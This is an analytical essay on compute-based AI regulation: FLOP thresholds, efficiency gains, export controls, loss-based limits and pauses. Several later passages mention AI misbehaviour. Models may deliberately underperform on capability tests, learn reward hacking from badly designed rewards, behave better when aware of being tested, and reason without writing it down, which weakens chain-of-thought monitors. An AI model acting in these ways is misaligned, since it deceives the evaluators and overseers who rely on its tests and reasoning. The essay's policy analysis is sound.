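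Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap survey to find out whether compute limits research. Managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Suppose they answer 1.2, 1.5 and 2 times as much. The separate gains multiply to 1.8, less than the 2 they expect from doubling both, so having too little of either input limits the gain from adding the other. If the separate gains multiplied to 2, the Cobb–Douglas function would describe the managers' research quite well. A randomized experiment would provide better evidence but would be much more expensive.

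The price of renting chips gives some public evidence about whether engineering is the main limit. It used to fall by about 30% a year, but Todd reported a 30% rise over four months in early 2026. If engineering were the main limit and many chips stood idle, companies would have little reason to pay more for additional ones. This evidence is imperfect because growing customer demand also raises the price.

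Benchmarks can't measure how much research AI does in practice. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes metrics for this, and for whether AI speeds up capabilities more than safety work and human oversight.

The best test of slow diffusion is to ask the same executives again. If most still report no effect after several more years of better models and growing AI budgets, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about the third date, however quickly the first one arrived. A rise in productivity at ordinary firms within months of a new model's release, without any reorganization, would be strong evidence against their view.

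## What the lag implies for rules based on compute

Governments use compute to regulate AI in two ways. Some laws place duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a stated number of FLOP, and export controls limit who can buy or rent advanced chips. Better software undermines both, because more efficient training methods produce an equally capable model with fewer FLOP, and better engineering gets more FLOP out of the same chips.

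### Why regulators chose compute

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that governments can control compute more easily than the other main ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. Anyone with a copy of an algorithm can pass it on for free, and nobody can take it back, whereas chips are physical objects. A large cluster is detectable because it fills whole buildings and draws as much power as a town. It is excludable because a supplier can refuse to sell chips and a cloud company can close an account. It is quantifiable because the number of chips, their speed and the hours they run give a rough total of FLOP. The best chips also depend on very few firms. NVIDIA designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features.

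All of these points are about hardware. A law that uses compute to identify dangerous models also assumes that a given number of FLOP produces a given level of capability, but software keeps changing that level.

### The thresholds in force

| Law | Training compute | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
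| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report for each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| SB 53, for developers with over $500 million in revenue | 10²⁶ operations | Also publish a safety framework and tell the state about risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Similar to SB 53, with 72 hours to report an incident |

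Both thresholds date from 2023, so they predate reasoning models. EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ that December. The 10²⁶ figure comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025.

Exceeding the EU's compute threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its test results or its number of business users. In California the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with less compute falls outside the duties however capable it is. From 2027 a state department will recommend updates to the definitions each year. Other governments may copy California, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices in implementing SB 53 to matter around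 the world.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In August the Commission gained the power to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The compute thresholds did not change during the year, but pressure to change them grew.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

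On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some considerably less. He attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish gave an example of the legal effect, saying that an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face fell outside regulation because of the 10²⁶ threshold.

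Outsiders had expected more growth. In 2025 Anthropic told the researcher Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Willison quoted the statement at the time. The later models may well have been much bigger and still have used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

The disclosure covers most but not all of the models. Replying on LessWrong to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir_Nesov wrote that the largest class, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If so, California's threshold still covers Anthropic's biggest models. But Kaplan expects that coverage to become less certain. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even with no limit on the pace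 of its research. It would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this is about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models and would burden small developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). In an October post, he had warned that a draft federal bill written by Anthropic would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

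Sacks's figure of 10²⁷ FLOP is far too high for most Claude models, as McCandlish's disclosure four days later shows. The worry about smaller firms is more reasonable. At 40% MFU, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, or $18 million at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A revenue test like California's would exempt most such firms. McCandlish says the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

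A fixed compute threshold covers more and more developers as chips get cheaper, which is Sacks's complaint. It also misses capable models when better methods let developers train them with less compute, which is McCandlish's. Raising the threshold eases the first problem but worsens the second, and lowering it does the reverse.

### A filter or a verdict

Sara Hooker, who wrote *The Hardware Lottery*, anticipated much of this in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She concludes that thresholds in their current form are shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of the paper's examples is Falcon 180B, released in 2023, which the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 outperformed within about a year. By the 6ND rule, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training Llama about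 7 × 10²³, so the better model used about a fifth of the compute.

Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which dangerous abilities will appear at a given amount of compute. Compute is also awkward to count, because developers and regulators have to agree on how to treat a model that learned from another model's output, or arithmetic at different precisions. As a partial remedy, Hooker suggests thresholds that change as the field advances, such as one that covers the top few percent of models released each year, combined with other measures of risk.

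A threshold set relative to the largest training runs would keep the number of regulated models manageable. But it would rise as leading developers use more compute, while the compute needed for any particular dangerous ability falls. If training a model that can help design a pathogen takes 10²⁵ FLOP this year and 10²⁴ in two years, the threshold would cover the first developer to build one but miss later developers who do it with less compute.

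In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds, although they agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They would use it only as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely, and would base decisions about safeguards on tests of the model itself. Compute has advantages over tests as a first filter. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, when there is no model to test, and with their existing methods they can't easily use less without getting a weaker model. Outsiders can check the figure against chip purchases and cloud bills. Because cost rises with compute, the filter also exempts most small developers and academics.

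The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. They differ over how many dangerous models the filter misses. Misses matter more than false alarms, because nobody examines the models a filter lets through, while a closer look at a harmless model only means some paperwork for its developer. By that standard, 10²⁶ no longer works well on its own for Anthropic's models. The EU's 10²⁵, which allows exceptions in both directions, fits Heim and Koessler's idea much better, but whether it will still work in 2029 depends on how fast methods improve.

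### The same model three years later

Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, and compute efficiency then triples every year. Chip counts in this example are for H100s running for 90 days at 40% MFU.

| Years later | FLOP needed for the same capability | Chips needed | What a 10²⁵ FLOP run is worth by the original method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 3,250 | 10²⁵ |
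| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,080 | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 120 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |

A cluster of 3,250 chips needs several megawatts of power, and its supplier will notice the order. A developer who needs only 120 chips could be one of a cloud company's many ordinary customers. The compute needed for the capability is now below every threshold in the earlier table, and it has also become much harder to detect, which removes much of what made compute attractive to regulators.

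*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two effects of greater efficiency. More developers can afford a given capability (the access effect), and developers who already had the compute can achieve more with it (the performance effect). Leading developers will therefore usually reach a new dangerous capability first, and the delay before others reach it gives the leaders and governments some time to prepare defenses.

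That time may be short. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and neither adds chips, the follower catches up with the leader's present model in 2.1 years, assuming efficiency triples every year and everyone learns the new methods. If both also quadruple their compute every year, it takes 11 months. The follower still has a tenth of the leader's compute, but the period in which only one company has the dangerous model is less than half as long.

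The threefold rate is uncertain. At the lowest estimate mentioned earlier, 1.5-fold a year, the capability would need 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years. At the highest, tenfold a year, it would need 10²² FLOP. The calculation also assumes that new methods work as well in small runs as in large ones. If some of the gain appears only at scale, as it did for transformers, leaders keep more of it and the capability spreads more slowly than the table implies.

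### Gains that cost almost no training compute

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued early in 2025 that lawmakers were relying on an increasingly outdated assumption that more capable AI comes from larger pretraining runs. Evidence suggested that progress from pretraining might be stalling, and companies were turning to reasoning at run time instead. Any stall was temporary, since OpenAI's pretraining loss fell quickly in 2026, but Caputo was right that a lot of capability would come from sources other than pretraining.

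Laws based on compute partly account for reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts it, along with fine-tuning, towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and according to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that Anthropic's figures include it as well. But compute used for reinforcement learning affects capability differently from compute used for pretraining. A developer could use reinforcement learning to turn a chatbot into a competent agent while adding only 10% to the model's total compute.

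Improving a model's scaffold doesn't change its training compute. Someone other than the developer may make these improvements months after release, so a regulator who examined the model at launch would have tested a weaker agent than the one people later use.

Run-time compute can also replace training compute. Suppose a dense model with 100 billion parameters took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Generating 10 million tokens on one hard task would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and 1,000 separate attempts of that length would take 2 × 10²¹, a five-thousandth of the training compute. If a program can test whether an answer is correct, as it can for a software exploit, the user needs only one success. A threshold could count run-time compute too, but ordinary customers account for most of it, and a busy harmless service would use far more than a small group working on one dangerous problem.

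### Counting operations and counting chips

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% MFU and 140 million at 20%, or 32,500 and 65,000 chips running for 90 days. A compute threshold applies equally to both runs because they require the same arithmetic. Export controls limit the number of chips, so a developer whose software achieves 20% MFU gets half as much useful compute under the same cap as one whose software achieves 40%.

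Export controls therefore restrict a laboratory more when its software uses chips poorly, even if the rules stay the same. When Huawei's researchers raised MFU on their own chips from 18.9% to 30.0%, the gain was equivalent to having 59% more chips. American rules rate a chip by its peak speed multiplied by the number of bits it works with, not by how much of that speed a Chinese laboratory can use. Including the usable share would be impractical because it differs between laboratories and changes within months.

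Number formats also affect the two kinds of rule differently. California counts integer and floating-point operations equally, whatever their precision. A developer who moves from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic gets more operations from each chip-hour, which weakens an export control. But the developer still reaches 10²⁶ operations after processing the same amount of text. Differences in precision can also confuse outsiders who try to estimate how much compute a model took. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations at 8 bits, but after McCandlish's disclosure revised this to a smaller run, probably at 16 bits.

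Until recently, Chinese laboratories could avoid the export controls by renting NVIDIA chips in data centers abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule treats rented chip time much like an exported chip, which makes sense because a training run doesn't depend on where the chips are.

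The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A company that wants the rule relaxed has reason to stress the harm. Taken at face value, the estimate implies a moderate effect on the gap with American models. A laboratory's newest model is three months old on average if it releases every six months, and six months old if it releases once a year. The gap would therefore widen by about three months, plus whatever the laboratory loses because each release is also weaker.

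The present gap is small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka calculates from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. Benchmark scores may overstate the ability of models tuned for them, and neither estimate includes models that the leading companies keep to themselves. Still, Chinese developers got this close with fewer chips, which suggests that efficient methods, learning from other companies' models and rented machines have made up for a good deal of the shortfall. Of these, the new rule acts directly only on rented machines.

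Under Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument, the open-weight gap is the time defenders have between when a capability first appears and when anyone can download it. That gap of three to seven months is long enough to patch some software but not to change a law.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed basing limits on different measurements, including pretraining loss. AI companies would agree on the limits and promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a stated milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before answering. Eight days later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how capable superintelligence may become, with safeguards required before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits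 on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

Unlike a FLOP threshold, a loss threshold accounts for better training methods. If researchers find a way to train the same predictor with a third of the compute, its FLOP count falls but its loss stays the same, so the loss threshold still applies. A METR employee quoted on Don't Worry About the Vase considers loss directionally much better than compute for this reason, but isn't sure it is the right measure for pacing. Pachocki adds that loss summarizes a broad range of abilities in one number, does not saturate as benchmarks do, and can give warning of abilities nobody has tested for. A developer can also measure it before the possibly risky stage of reinforcement learning.

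Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki didn't name a first limit. But in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model had already reached 0.732. If loss kept falling at the rate METR fitted for 2026, 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 two and a half months after that model and 0.68 after four months. Any limit in that range would have to be agreed very soon.

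The companies would first have to agree on units. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token and would make Anthropic look closer to any fixed limit than it is. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is easy and that Pachocki had made no specific proposal yet. They are probably right about the tokenizer, but choosing a common test text may be harder, since OpenAI measures loss on its own code and Anthropic on its own data.

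Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it misses the effects of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index. The later o3 had a higher loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A limit set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss sets a minimum for a model's capabilities but no maximum.

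Kaplan also expects developers to distort the number once it becomes a limit. Near the end of pretraining, developers normally shrink the corrections they make to the model, which lowers its loss. A company close to the limit could skip part of this step, pass the test, and make up the difference during reinforcement learning. Other training objectives or a mismatch in the format of the test text would have a similar effect. Developers could do any of this without meaning to cheat, and customers would never notice, because they don't buy models for their low loss. Making a model look worse on a broad capability index is harder, because the company would have to ship a worse product or lie about its results, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie.

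Davidmanheim agrees that a developer could quite easily spoil the loss on a particular dataset, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game. A model that recognizes a capability test might also deliberately underperform on it. Nothing similar is known for a base model's loss, which measures how well the model predicts text.

Kaplan's last objection is about safety. If a limit covered only pretraining, companies would do more reinforcement learning on smaller base models, or slip ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to raise its score in ways nobody wanted. As evidence that a stronger base model helps, Kaplan published results from automated audits of four models that had the same training after pretraining. A lower score in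 these audits means less misaligned behavior.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Four models from one company are weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, which may be the only reason it behaved better. There is also a risk on the other side, because OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing down their reasoning, which leaves chain-of-thought monitors with less to check. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will improve too. It is unclear which risk is greater, but the objection shows that limiting one stage of training will push effort into the other.

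### What a pause on hardware leaves running

People who want to slow AI down often propose freezing the supply of chips or the size of training runs, because governments can verify both. Researchers would keep finding better methods during such a freeze, and the outcome would depend on whether developers were allowed to use them.

In the next table, a pause lasts two years. Without the pause, the supply of chips would grow 3.3-fold a year. Compute efficiency triples every year, including during the pause.

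| What the pause holds constant | Growth in effective compute during the pause | Jump when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of chips | 9× | none |
| FLOP per training run | 9× | 11× |
| Best pretraining loss | none | 98× |
| Supply of chips, and no new large models | none | 9× |

Freezing the supply of chips doesn't build up an overhang, because developers use each improvement as it arrives. The drawback is that progress continues. Engineers could also roughly double the useful arithmetic from existing clusters, and would have a strong incentive to do so when chips are scarce. A cap on FLOP per run allows the same progress while unused chips pile up. A cap on loss stops that kind of progress but lets both unused chips and unused methods accumulate, so lifting it all at once would cause the most abrupt change of any rule in the table. A series of small steps, as Pachocki proposes, would release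 the backlog more gradually.

Efficiency would probably grow less than threefold a year if the supply of chips were frozen, because experiments need compute. If it grew by only 50% a year, the 9× in the table would become 2.25×. Forecasters disagree about how much research would slow, and this becomes harder to predict as AI agents do more of the research.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects to limits on models because such limits create a backlog of methods. If a rival stole that backlog, the pause would probably end suddenly. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on compute or, as a second choice, a compulsory delay before companies deploy new models. Davidmanheim would start by stopping all training until there are agreed rules.

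Better methods also shorten the time a pause can last, because they shrink the smallest cluster worth hiding. Suppose an agreement monitors every cluster with more than 1,000 H100s (an invented limit). An unmonitored cluster of that size can do 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year at 40% MFU. If efficiency triples annually, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only that much in 1.9 years. A capability that needs 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, Nesov's guess for an early Fable model, would take 2.9 years to fall to that level.

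backslashN sees McCandlish's disclosure as bad news for this kind of agreement. Plan A, one of the proposed frameworks, would have made algorithmic progress public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit it. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than its authors had modeled, so the pause could not last as long. Nesov thinks this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need, which nobody outside the companies knows. The disclosure shortens a pause without making it useless, since two years can be worth a lot to people working on safeguards. But an agreement that publishes every efficiency gain would use up that time faster than one that keeps them secret.

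### A measure for gains from software alone

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: the capabilities of the finished model, its ability to escape monitoring, and AI's part in developing new systems (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check these measures, including on models that are never released to the public. Kaplan also links the plan to a cooling-off period, in which a company would wait a number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research.

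Testing the finished model catches gains from any source, including reinforcement learning and a better scaffold. But Kinniment and colleagues found that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, which weakens the tests. Testing also reveals a gain only after the developer has built the model, and doesn't show whether the gain came from more chips or better methods.

Measures of the research process can give earlier warning. In its post on the pace of development inside AI companies, Anthropic proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents that do it, and how the company divides its compute. A rise in the share of research done by AI would suggest that methods may soon improve faster, even if training runs stay the same size. But like OpenAI's agent-workdays, this share measures effort rather than results.

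A regulator could isolate the effect of software by holding compute fixed. Every six months, each leading developer would train a model from scratch with its best current methods and exactly 10²⁴ FLOP, then run it on a confidential set of tasks with a fixed budget per task. Any improvement would come from methods, data, reinforcement learning or the scaffold. At 40% MFU, the training run would take about 700,000 H100-hours and cost under $2 million at $2.50 an hour, a trivial amount for these companies. A larger run every year or two would catch methods that only help at larger scale. The developer could use a stronger model to write the training data only if that compute counted towards the total. Otherwise, it could bring in outside compute unnoticed.

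A regulator could also use the results to keep a legal threshold up to date. If the fixed-compute model now matches what used to take three times as much compute, the regulator would lower the threshold to a third of its previous level. But a smaller firm without the leaders' unpublished methods might cross the new threshold with a much weaker model. Heim and Koessler's filter can handle this, as long as a quick test of the model is enough to release the firm from the heavier duties.

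Developers would object to revealing how efficient they are. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company had the right to redact any non-public information, and said its redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. A regulator could receive the fixed-compute results on similar terms and publish only the change in the threshold, although rivals would still learn from it roughly how much the leaders' methods had improved.
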